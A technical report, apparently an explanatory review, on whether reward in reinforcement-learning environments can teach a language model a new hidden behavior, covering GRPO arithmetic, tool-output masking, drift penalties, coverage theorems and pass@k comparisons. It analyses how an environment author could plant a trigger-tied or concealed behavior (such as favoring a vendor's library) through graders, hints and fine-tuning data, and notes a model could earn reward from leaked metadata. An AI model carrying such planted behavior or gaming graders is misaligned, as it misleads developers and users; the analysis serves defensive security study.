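# Can reward alone teach a language model a new hidden behavior? Exploration limits in reinforcement learning environments

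## What an environment author controls, and what counts as a new behavior

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics, programming and tool use especially well because a program can check the result.

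Each task is packaged as an environment, which contains the prompt, the files or other state the model starts with, the tools it may use, and a grader that scores the attempt. The people who write environments need not be the people who train the model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model with software that accepts any environment from a public platform.

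This arrangement raises a security question, because an environment author might want the trained model to have a hidden behavior. The author can reward that behavior only when the model attempts it. How much the author could achieve therefore depends on whether reward can produce a behavior that the model does not show at the start, or can only strengthen one that it already shows occasionally.

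### One training step

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given the input. One complete attempt at a task, including any tool calls, is a rollout. Policy-gradient training samples rollouts from the policy and makes the better-rated ones more likely. A common method of this type is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about training runs on one or a few graphics processors, walks through a GRPO step roughly as follows:

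1. The training software draws a batch of prompts from the task collection.
2. The current model writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, often eight or sixteen. The software records the probability that the model gave to each token it chose.
3. The grader turns each rollout into a number, the reward.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
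5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A cap stops the push once a token's probability has moved by about 20 percent from the recorded value.
6. The updated model writes the rollouts for the next batch.

The advantage of rollout *i* is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

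In a group of eight rollouts where one succeeds (reward 1) and seven fail (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 = −0.38. The standard deviation here divides by eight, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026); software that divides by seven gives +2.47 and −0.35.

| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
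|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A lone success in a group gets a large advantage, which favors rare behavior, but only if the behavior appears in the group at all. If all eight attempts get the same reward, whether they were all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group provides no learning signal. In Verma's first serious run, the task was beyond the model, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. However, a model can still learn when most steps have zero reward. On a 32-billion-parameter model, Verma saw zero reward in seventy percent of the steps and nearly stopped the training, yet the model was learning steadily from the steps in which some attempts succeeded. These are single runs by one practitioner, but the formula predicts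 both results.

The formula also limits what an author can do by paying more. If the one success in the example earned 0.1 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the advantage would still be +2.65. What counts is how a rollout compares with the others on the same prompt. (Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, and there the size of the reward does matter.)

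Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a successful rollout happens to contain an odd remark, the update makes the remark more likely along with the solution. Unless the grader's score depends on the remark, these effects should tend to cancel over many groups, because the remark also appears in failed rollouts.

### Who controls what

An environment author supplies the task and the program that grades it. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project on models that operate graphical interfaces, requires an instruction, an initial state, a reference end state and a program that scores the state the model leaves behind. The program must give 0 to the initial state and 1 to the reference end state. *RLVE* (2025) defines an environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier, or grader. The generator is needed because one environment usually yields many episodes. In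 a sorting environment, for instance, the list's length and contents change from one episode to the next. The author decides what varies between episodes and what stays the same.

In tasks with several turns, the author also decides what the model sees. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such tasks as partially observable. The model receives only an observation of the environment's full state, which can change with each action. Tool replies are observations, and they can depend on what the model has just done. The reward can be sparse, given only when the whole target behavior appears, or dense, with partial credit for coming closer.

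An author can also reward unintended behavior. *gpu-train-debug*, a publicly released environment, gives the model broken training-job configurations to diagnose and fix. In an early version, the prompt's metadata leaked the answers. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 on that version and 0.296 after the leak was fixed. A model trained on the early version could have earned full reward by reading the metadata, without diagnosing anything.

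The developer controls the rest:

- the starting model, meaning the model as it is when reinforcement learning begins
- the algorithm and its settings, such as the group size and the number of steps
- the penalty for drifting from the starting model
- the mix of tasks, their order, and any filters, for example on difficulty

These settings differ a good deal between projects. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a drift penalty with a weight of 0.04. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of models that work in a command-line terminal, used 16 rollouts and, by default, no drift penalty. An environment author may not know any of these values.

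*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) traces the outcome of training to the starting model, the prompts and the reward function. An environment author influences only the prompts and the reward, and only for the author's own tasks, which may be a small part of the training mix.

### Why the model does not directly imitate a tool reply

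An environment author can place a demonstration of the wanted behavior in a file or a tool reply. The model normally does not learn from it by imitation, because the training software masks this text from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

A rollout with tools is one sequence of tokens, some from the model and some from the environment. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use a search engine and marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the search engine returned it. This mask limits both the policy-gradient objective and the drift penalty to tokens marked 1. Without it, training on a rollout with a positive advantage would also make the model more likely to generate the retrieved passages.

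The mask was meant to keep training stable, not to provide security. In a test that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, the average score on seven question-answering datasets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a smaller model with several tools, removing the mask made the reward collapse to −1. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same masking rule, and Shrivastava and colleagues describe it as standard in GRPO.

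Suppose the task is to repair a program, and one of the project's files contains a demonstration:

| Part of the rollout | Source | Does the reward update act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | environment | no |
| Command to open the file | model | yes |
| File contents, with the demonstration | environment | no |
| Change to the program | model | yes |
| Test output | environment | no |
| Closing message | model | yes |

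So the author writes none of the tokens that the update acts on. The demonstration can still affect training because the model reads it before writing the next tokens. The model may then produce something similar in its own change to the program, and reward can make those tokens more likely. Text or state that makes the target behavior more likely in this way is a hint. The update strengthens the behavior in a context that contains the hint, so experiments are needed to test whether the behavior persists without it.

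The mask also depends on software that correctly sorts tokens by source, and some text is hard to sort. When the model in *Search-R1* makes an invalid move, the software adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the rollout. This text reads like the model's own words, but the published definition of the mask does not cover it because neither the model nor the search engine produced it.

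Some developers train the model on tool output instead of masking it. ECHO keeps the usual reward update on the model's own tokens and adds a second loss that trains the model to predict what the terminal prints. On TerminalBench-2.0, a test of command-line work, this raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.70 percent with GRPO alone to 5.17 percent. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) tries a similar change in supervised fine-tuning on recorded tool use, where developers also normally exclude tool output from the training targets. Training this way gives environment authors a more direct way to influence the model, because the model learns to predict the text of tool replies. Predicting what a terminal will print is different from choosing to write it, but both use the same weights, and the higher success rate suggests that what the model learns from predicting replies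 carries over to its actions.

### What supervised fine-tuning can do that reward cannot

*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with one general formula, in which each training output has a weight that determines how strongly the model is pushed toward or away from it. In supervised fine-tuning, the outputs come from a dataset and the weight is always 1. In GRPO, the outputs come from the current model and the weight depends mainly on the advantage. If somebody writes an answer into the dataset that the model would produce once in a billion attempts, supervised fine-tuning trains on it at full weight, but GRPO will in practice never train on that answer because the model won't sample it.

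Verma's search agent is a small example of the difference. At first its search queries were malformed, so every rollout failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some rollouts passed and others failed, and reinforcement learning began to work with the same reward function.

The developer normally chooses the examples for supervised fine-tuning, but environments can be used at that stage too. Senghaas and colleagues report that Prime Intellect's environments are also used to generate synthetic data and to support supervised fine-tuning. If a stronger model works through an environment and the developer fine-tunes a weaker model on the rollouts that the grader scores highest, the weaker model may imitate behavior that it would never have sampled. The environment's author would then have bypassed the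 limit on exploration without any change to the reinforcement learning.

### Four senses of "new"

People who disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach new behavior often mean different things by "new". For example, an environment author might want a coding model to favor one software vendor's products.

**A new output or skill** is something that the starting model practically never produces, whatever the prompt. An example is the use of a vendor's unreleased library whose function names appear nowhere in the model's training data. How strongly "practically never" can be claimed depends on the number of samples checked. Clay and colleagues estimated starting probabilities, the chance that the starting model shows a given behavior on a given prompt, from 10,000 samples in one experiment and 128 in another. At 95 percent confidence, a behavior that never appears in 10,000 samples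 could still have a true rate as high as about 0.03 percent, and one that never appears in 128 samples could have a rate of a little over 2 percent.

**A new condition** ties an existing behavior to a trigger, an input feature that sets off the behavior. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. For example, the model may already recommend the vendor's well-known library from time to time. After training, it does so whenever a certain phrase appears in the project, and otherwise no more often than before. The recommendation could already have been likely before training, and only its link to the phrase is new.

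**A new combination** joins skills that the model has but rarely uses together. If a behavior takes four independent steps, and the model takes each in one attempt out of ten, all four occur together in one attempt out of 10,000. Clay and colleagues report something close to this in mathematics. When the grader gave credit for partial steps, the trained model joined such steps into valid solutions that differed from the reference solution. However, the starting model had already solved the problem in about 4 percent of attempts, so the correct answer itself was not a new output.

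**A new goal** is one that the model pursues across situations, including some that no environment covered. With such a goal, our coding model might recommend the vendor's library, find fault with competitors' code and steer a discussion of budgets toward the vendor's products. Each action could seem ordinary on its own. Rising reward on the training tasks cannot show that the model has a goal, because a narrow habit would raise the reward just as well. Showing that requires tests in situations unlike the training tasks.

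An experiment can settle one of these cases without settling the others. Verma writes that reinforcement learning "cannot teach from scratch", and the example given is a hard task with an all-or-nothing reward, where the model never produced a correct output. A study that plants a trigger for a behavior the model already has does not contradict that claim.

### What "concealed" means

A behavior is concealed if it is absent from ordinary use and not evident to the developer. Both conditions are necessary. A slight preference for the vendor's library is not concealed, even if nobody notices it, because it affects ordinary use. A behavior tied to a rare phrase is absent from ordinary use, but it is not concealed if a developer can find the phrase within minutes by reading the grader's code. The model need not intend to conceal the behavior.

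Reward can only strengthen what the model did during training, so every instance that it strengthened was in a rollout that the developer could have saved and read. This makes the second part harder for an author to achieve. But it would be hard for a developer to read all the rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 training questions with 64 rollouts for each, or more than nine million rollouts in one pass.

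## Theory: how reward acts on behavior that is rarely sampled

Reward strengthens only behavior that appears in a rollout, so a behavior's starting probability largely determines how quickly reward can strengthen it. Basic calculus and probability are enough to show the size of this effect. Researchers have also proved theorems about this limit, under assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

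### The gradient is an average over the model's own samples

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to output y, and r(y) for the reward that the grader gives to it. The average reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Training moves the model's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. The grader's score for a given output does not depend on the weights, so only π changes:

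∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible outputs. But a rule of calculus, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), turns it into

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

Every term now has the weight π(y), so the sum is an average over outputs sampled from the model. The training software can estimate this average from a handful of rollouts. It doesn't need the grader's derivative, so any program that returns a number can be the grader.

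Now suppose that the grader gives 1 to outputs that show a target behavior and 0 to everything else. The average reward J is then simply p, the probability of the behavior, and the formula becomes

∇J = p × (average of ∇log π(y) over outputs that show the behavior)

The factor p causes the exploration problem. Other things being equal, a behavior with a probability of one in a million gets a push 35,000 times weaker than one with a probability of 3.5 percent.

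GRPO uses the advantage in place of r(y). This strengthens the push from a lone success in a group of eight, which has an advantage of 2.65 instead of a reward of 1. But when p is small, groups with a success still occur at a rate proportional to p, so the average push remains proportional to p.

A toy model with one adjustable number s, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), shows how this affects learning over time. The slope of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. If training follows this slope in small steps at a constant learning rate, reaching 50 percent from 0.5 percent takes about six times as long as reaching it from 3.5 percent. Starting from one in a million takes about 29,000 times as long as starting from 3.5 percent. Most of that time passes while p is still close to its starting value. For example, going from 0.5 to 1 percent takes nearly half of the time needed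 to go from 0.5 to 50 percent. A reward curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply is therefore not evidence that the model has suddenly found something new.

### How often a group contains a success

The gradient formula describes an average. In an actual run, a behavior either appears in a group of rollouts or it doesn't. Each rollout misses the behavior with probability 1 − p, and a group of G independent rollouts misses it every time with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains at least one success is therefore

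1 − (1 − p)^G

Clay and colleagues measured starting probabilities of roughly 3.5 percent and 0.5 percent for two small Qwen models (a publicly available family from the Chinese company Alibaba) on the task of producing a particular movie quote. With groups of eight, the formula gives:

| Starting probability | Chance of a success in a group of eight | Average number of groups until one has a success |
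|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 24.8% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.0008% (8 in a million) | 125,000 |

The model at 3.5 percent did eventually learn the quote from a sparse reward, and the one at 0.5 percent did not.

A larger group is more likely to contain a rare behavior at least once. With 64 rollouts per group instead of eight, a behavior that occurs in 0.5 percent of rollouts appears in 27 percent of groups. However, this takes eight times as many rollouts, and the average number of successes per rollout stays the same.

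Whether a rare behavior ever appears depends on its rate and on the total number of rollouts on the author's own tasks. The *DeepSeekMath* run had about nine million rollouts, so it would have contained about nine instances of a one-in-a-million behavior if every task had allowed the behavior to occur. If the author had supplied only one percent of the tasks, the chance of even one instance would have been about 9 percent. A behavior that occurs in 0.5 percent of rollouts would have appeared about 460 times in those same tasks. These figures ignore learning during the run, which would raise the counts after the first successes.

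The developer can change the odds of learning a rarely sampled behavior by changing the algorithm. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for unusual outputs. For each rollout, the software averages the model's internal activations over all tokens and compares this average with those of the other rollouts in the group. The more it differs, the larger the bonus added to the rollout's reward.

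With such a bonus, the eight rewards in a group are no longer identical when every attempt fails, so the group still provides a learning signal. But that signal favors novelty in general and does not lead toward an environment author's target, and the author cannot switch the bonus on.

### What a drift penalty allows

Many training runs penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. Write q for the starting model's probabilities and b for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximize

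average reward − b × KL(π‖q)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by

π*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

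average reward − b × KL(π‖q) = b log Z − b × KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy for a reward with a drift penalty is π*, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, and then rescales.

If the target behavior earns R and everything else earns zero, the odds of the behavior follow a simple rule:

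new odds = old odds × exp(R/b)

To reach 50 percent, the odds must become 1, so R/b must equal log((1 − p)/p).

| Starting probability | Average number of rollouts per success | R/b needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 | 3.3 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 5.3 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The average number of samples needed to find a behavior with probability p grows in proportion to 1/p, but the reward needed to make it common despite the penalty grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The *DeepSeekMath* penalty weight of 0.04 and a reward of 1 give R/b = 25, which would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behavior above 99.99 percent, though the comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards. With settings like these, the penalty does little to suppress such a behavior once the model has found it. The main difficulty is finding it, and the formula can't be used to estimate how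 long that takes.

In the same solution, all outputs with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative proportions don't change. Suppose a grader rewards any mention of a vendor's library, and the starting model mentions it in a comment nine times as often as it imports it. The best policy mentions the library far more often, but still with nine comments for every import. To favor imports over comments, the author has to write a grader that rewards only imports, and then only imports, the rarer behavior, count toward p.

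A starting probability of exactly zero stays zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. Much of the argument about whether reward can create behavior depends on how relevant this case is.

### How partial credit changes the arithmetic

In the earlier example of a behavior with four independent steps, the model takes each step in one attempt out of ten. If the grader rewards only the complete behavior, the first reward comes after about 10,000 samples on average.

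If the grader rewards the first step alone until the model takes it reliably, then the second, and so on, each step needs about ten samples to appear, and all four need about 40. In general, for k steps with probability s each, the number of samples falls from (1/s)^k to k/s.

This idealized calculation assumes that one success is enough to learn a step, that the model then takes the step every time, and that learning one step leaves the others unchanged. If the model instead takes each learned step in 80 percent of attempts, the total rises only from 40 to about 58. If every step needs many successes before the model learns it, both totals grow by the same factor and their ratio remains 250 to 1. A very rare step is a more serious problem. If one step in the chain has a probability of one in a million, that step still needs about a million samples, no matter how much reward the other steps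 receive.

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even a very small difference in partial credit can produce a large advantage. If seven rollouts score 0.10 and one scores 0.12, the best one gets the same advantage as a single success among seven failures. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore still push the model toward the target, provided some failures are closer to it than others and the grader ranks them correctly.

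Clay and colleagues conclude that the exploration limit applies only to sparse rewards, and that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach a behavior the model initially has almost no chance of producing. One of their dense rewards scores a text by its edit distance from the target, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A random sentence is very unlikely to match the whole target, but some sentences in a group will usually be slightly closer to it than others.

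Partial credit can help the model find the behavior, but it does not cancel the drift penalty. With R/b = 25, a behavior whose starting probability is below about 1.4 × 10^−11 cannot reach 50 percent under the best policy, even if partial credit guides the model toward it step by step. Rewarding near misses raises this minimum starting probability, because those outputs compete with the target. The limit does not apply to runs without a drift penalty.

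### What the theorems prove

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, proved a result about exact zeros in the first version of their paper. The support of a policy is the set of correct outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Their theorem is

support(π) ⊆ support(q)

for any model π that policy-gradient training produces from q. The proof goes update by update. At the start, the two models are identical. If an output has probability zero at some point, the model never samples it, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The proof concludes that its probability is still zero after the update.

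The last step works if each output has its own probability setting, as in a large lookup table. It does not follow for a neural network, where an update from one output changes weights that also determine the probabilities of others. The premise is also hard to meet because, as Wu and colleagues note, the softmax function at the end of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. A corollary about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, has the same weakness. It compares the two models as k grows without limit, but if both give correct answers any positive probability, both limits are 1.

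Another theorem from that version covers outputs that are merely rare. It considers a single update that multiplies probabilities by the reward factor and then mixes in a share γ of some exploration policy. If an output's starting probability is at most τ, and the current model's drift from the start is at most δ, its probability after the update is at most

(1 − γ) exp(1/b) (τ + √(2δ)) + γ

for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound is valid but loose. With b = 1, no exploration and a drift of only 0.01, it comes to 38 percent, whether τ is one in a million or exactly zero. The drift term is so much larger than the starting probability that the bound says little about a particular rare behavior.

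A later version of the paper is more favorable to reward. It proves that the exact solution with a drift penalty multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor of at least one. Pass@k therefore cannot fall for any k, and a correct answer that was too rare to find in practice can become common enough to find. The losses at large k that Wu and colleagues measured in trained models must come from something the exact solution leaves out.

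Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the cost of sampling. Their theorem covers every algorithm that learns about outputs by sampling them, and so it reaches well beyond GRPO. They measure the starting model's coverage with the coefficient

C = the largest value of π*(y|x)/q(y|x) over all prompts x and outputs y

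where π* is again the best policy under the drift penalty. A large C means that the starting model gives little probability to something that the best policy does often. In the example with one rewarded behavior, C is the behavior's final probability divided by p. If the best policy shows the behavior nearly always, C is about 200 for a start at 0.5 percent and about a million for a start at one in a million.

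The proof uses a simplified language model in which

π_θ(y|x) is proportional to q(y|x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/b)

Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d numbers that describes the prompt and the output, and training adjusts only θ, a list of d weights. Foster and colleagues compare this to a network in which training changes only the last layer. The algorithm may choose any prompt and any θ, and receives one sample each time, together with that sample's description φ. The theorem further assumes that θ and φ have length at most 1, that rewards differ by at most 1 and that the best policy belongs to the family. Under these conditions, an algorithm that must handle every problem with coverage coefficient up to C needs either a number of reward queries of at least one eighth of all possible outputs, or a number of samples of at least

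constant × min{exp(b²d/2), exp(1/(2b)), C}

The proof uses a problem with one prompt and one hidden output with a high reward. The starting model rarely produces this output. The other models in the family also rarely produce it, unless θ points almost exactly in the right direction. An algorithm can find the output either by searching through the possible directions, whose number grows exponentially with d, or by drawing about C samples from the starting model.

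The theorem limits computation, not the amount of reward data. XPO, an earlier algorithm that Foster and colleagues use for comparison, needs a number of reward queries that grows only with d² and the desired accuracy, however poor the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. This distinction offers little help to an environment author, because a grader program can score outputs with little compute and the hard part is producing an output worth scoring.

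In the same paper, an algorithm that draws many samples from the starting model and obtains rewards only for the most informative ones comes close to the lower bound. Good coverage is therefore sufficient as well as necessary for efficient learning in this simplified model. The paper also shows that coverage for each token can replace coverage for the whole sequence if the algorithm can also explore step by step and the best policy can be written as a model that produces one token at a time. For a sequence of 20 tokens, each twice as likely under the best policy as under the starting model, the ratio is about a million for the whole sequence but only 2 for each token. This result is a rigorous analogue of the four-step calculation, but it requires an algorithm that can return to intermediate points and explore from there.

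Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a simpler procedure, Best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. It does not change any weights. Their measure is the coverage profile

Cov_N(π‖q) = the probability, over prompts x and outputs y drawn from π, that π(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

Here π is a policy that does the task well, and q is the pretrained model. The profile measures how often the good policy produces an output that the model would produce at least N times less often, so a lower value is better. If the good policy always gives the same output and the model gives it with probability 0.5 percent, the good policy gives it 200 times as often. The profile is then 1 for N = 100 and 0 for N = 1,000.

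Chen and colleagues prove that, with a number of samples proportional to N, the gap in reward between the good policy and Best-of-N matches the coverage profile up to constant factors. Coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work well. This result applies when a developer uses an environment to select rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, because keeping the best of several attempts is Best-of-N.

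It does not prove the same for GRPO, where Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" and refer to experiments. Clay and colleagues reasonably present their failed runs as evidence for the coverage principle, but the evidence for reinforcement learning remains experimental.

The rest of the paper asks how pretraining produces coverage. It assumes that the model family contains the distribution that generated the training data, and that this data already includes good answers to the task with some minimum probability. One of the simpler results is

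Cov_N(π‖q) ≤ KL(π‖q) / log(N/e)

for N of at least e, where π is now the data distribution. With a divergence of 2, the bound is 0.34 for N = 1,000 and still 0.16 for N = 1,000,000. The main theorems show that next-token prediction can achieve much better coverage than this bound suggests, because coverage need not get worse as sequences get longer.

A model can have good coverage on average and still miss a particular behavior. Suppose one document in 10,000 shows some behavior, and a model trained on a small sample never saw it and gives it probability zero. By the definition above, the coverage profile is only 0.0001, which is excellent, but Best-of-N will never find the behavior, however large N is. An environment author who wants a rare, specific behavior therefore cannot infer from a model's general quality that the model covers it.

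### What shared weights change

All of these results leave a gap where the weights of a real network connect one output to another. Suppose that training samples output y on prompt x with advantage A and takes a small step with learning rate η. The effect on a different output y′ on a different prompt x′ is approximately

change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η A × ∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)

The last part is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive when the same weight changes make both outputs more likely, negative when changes that make one more likely make the other less likely, and near zero when changes that affect one barely affect the other. The product can be nonzero even if the model has never sampled y′. In a lookup table with a separate row for each prompt, the product is zero whenever the prompts differ, which is the case the zero-stays-zero proof covers.

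In the model that Foster and colleagues study, all outputs share the same weights θ. But their lower bound comes from a worst case in which other outputs reveal almost nothing about the hidden one. It rules out an algorithm guaranteed to find every rare behavior efficiently, and does not show that a particular rare behavior in a particular language model is hard to find. Their model also keeps the descriptions φ fixed, whereas full training changes a network's internal representations.

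Suppose a coding model imports a certain library in one in a million attempts at ordinary projects, but in 20 percent of attempts when the prompt asks for an unusual choice. Training on the second kind of prompt would produce many successes to reward. If the shared weights carry the effect over and raise the probability in ordinary projects to one in a thousand, the wait for a success there drops from 125,000 groups of eight attempts to about 125. Reward can then act on the ordinary prompts directly. These numbers are invented, and theory does not predict how large such a transfer would be or even whether it would be positive.

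Because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, there is no sharp line between behavior that a model has and behavior that it lacks. A specific sequence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10^−60, which is positive but too small for any training run to sample the sequence. Wu and colleagues therefore count an output as available only if its probability is above a small threshold ε. Where to set ε depends on how many rollouts the developer can run, so a behavior that is out of reach in a small run may be within reach in a large one.

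p also depends on what the grader accepts, because it is the total probability of all outputs that earn the reward. A grader that requires one exact sentence has a much smaller p than one that accepts any paraphrase. Defining a behavior broadly makes it easier to find but gives the author less control over the form that the model learns.

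## Comparisons of trained models with their starting models

Theory does not settle whether training can give a model abilities it practically lacked before, so researchers have compared trained models with their starting models, and the results conflict. Most of these comparisons use mathematics, programming or document search, where a grader can check thousands of attempts.

### How the pass@k test works

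The comparisons rely on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and when k is in the hundreds it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

If training only sharpens the model, it raises the frequency of correct answers that the model already gave occasionally. The trained model then scores higher at small k, but the starting model catches up as k grows. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead even at large k.

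In an invented example with ten problems, the starting model solves eight, each in 10 percent of attempts. The trained model solves only six, but each in 80 percent of attempts.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 48% |
| 8 | 46% | 60% |
| 64 | 80% | 60% |

The curves cross just after 13 attempts because the trained model can no longer solve two of the eight problems the starting model can solve. If it could still solve all eight, both curves would end at 80 percent.

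To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c of correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One correct answer in 256 samples gives a pass@8 of 3.1 percent and a pass@256 of 100 percent. At the right-hand end of a curve, where k equals n, a single answer can therefore decide whether a problem counts as solved.

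### Evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled released models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, along with their starting models, up to 1,024 times per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and ran further tests on programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting models usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

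Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and kept another 821 for testing. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
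| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, single-attempt accuracy more than quadrupled, while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. On the test problems, pass@256 fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems.

The tables in Yue and colleagues' paper contain exceptions to this pattern, which they describe as consistent. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the starting model at k = 256. The starting model already solved 96.2 percent of that set, so there was little room for improvement. With longer training, the GRPO model fell below the starting model there too, dropping from 97.2 percent after 150 steps to 95.4 percent after 450.

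Lists of the individual problems each model solved are more direct evidence. A trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, and its starting model solved those 19 and four more. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved only one problem that the starting model did not.

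A model can also reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the starting model's rare successes. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems from a school-level test set, each of which the model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts.

By contrast, supervised fine-tuning kept a related Qwen model clearly above its starting model along the whole curve. DeepSeek had trained this model on reasoning written by the much stronger R1. The result is expected, because supervised fine-tuning does not depend on what the model being trained samples.

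Verma repeated the test on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and cancelled a planned longer run because of the result. After 200 steps, pass@1 was 2.1 points higher, but pass@64 had fallen from 0.667 to 0.633. With only 30 problems, that is a drop from 20 solved to 19, which chance could easily produce. The ten problems that the starting model never solved stayed unsolved, but zero out of ten is compatible with training that makes about a quarter of such problems solvable.

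Verma also measured where training changed the model. On 2,048 tokens of mathematical text, 99.8 percent of the total shift occurred in the half of the tokens where the starting model was less certain, and half of the total shift occurred in the most uncertain 5 percent. Training mostly changed choices between continuations that were already plausible under the starting model. But the starting model had generated all of this text by always picking its most likely token, so the measurement could not detect continuations that only the trained model would write.

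Some gains in accuracy come from neither new skill nor better reasoning. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with starting models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, using eight attempts per problem. Yang split each change in accuracy into three parts:

- finishing, where the model answers before it hits the token limit
- reliability, where finished answers are right more often
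- reach, where the trained model solves problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse

At tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

Yang then examined 121 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem within eight attempts. In 87 of them, the starting model succeeded within 56 further attempts. In another 22, the difference did not recur when Yang generated the answers again. Nine were due to the form of the answer, and three involved real physics. Most of the apparent new ability was therefore ability that the starting model already had but used less often.

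### Better sampling without training

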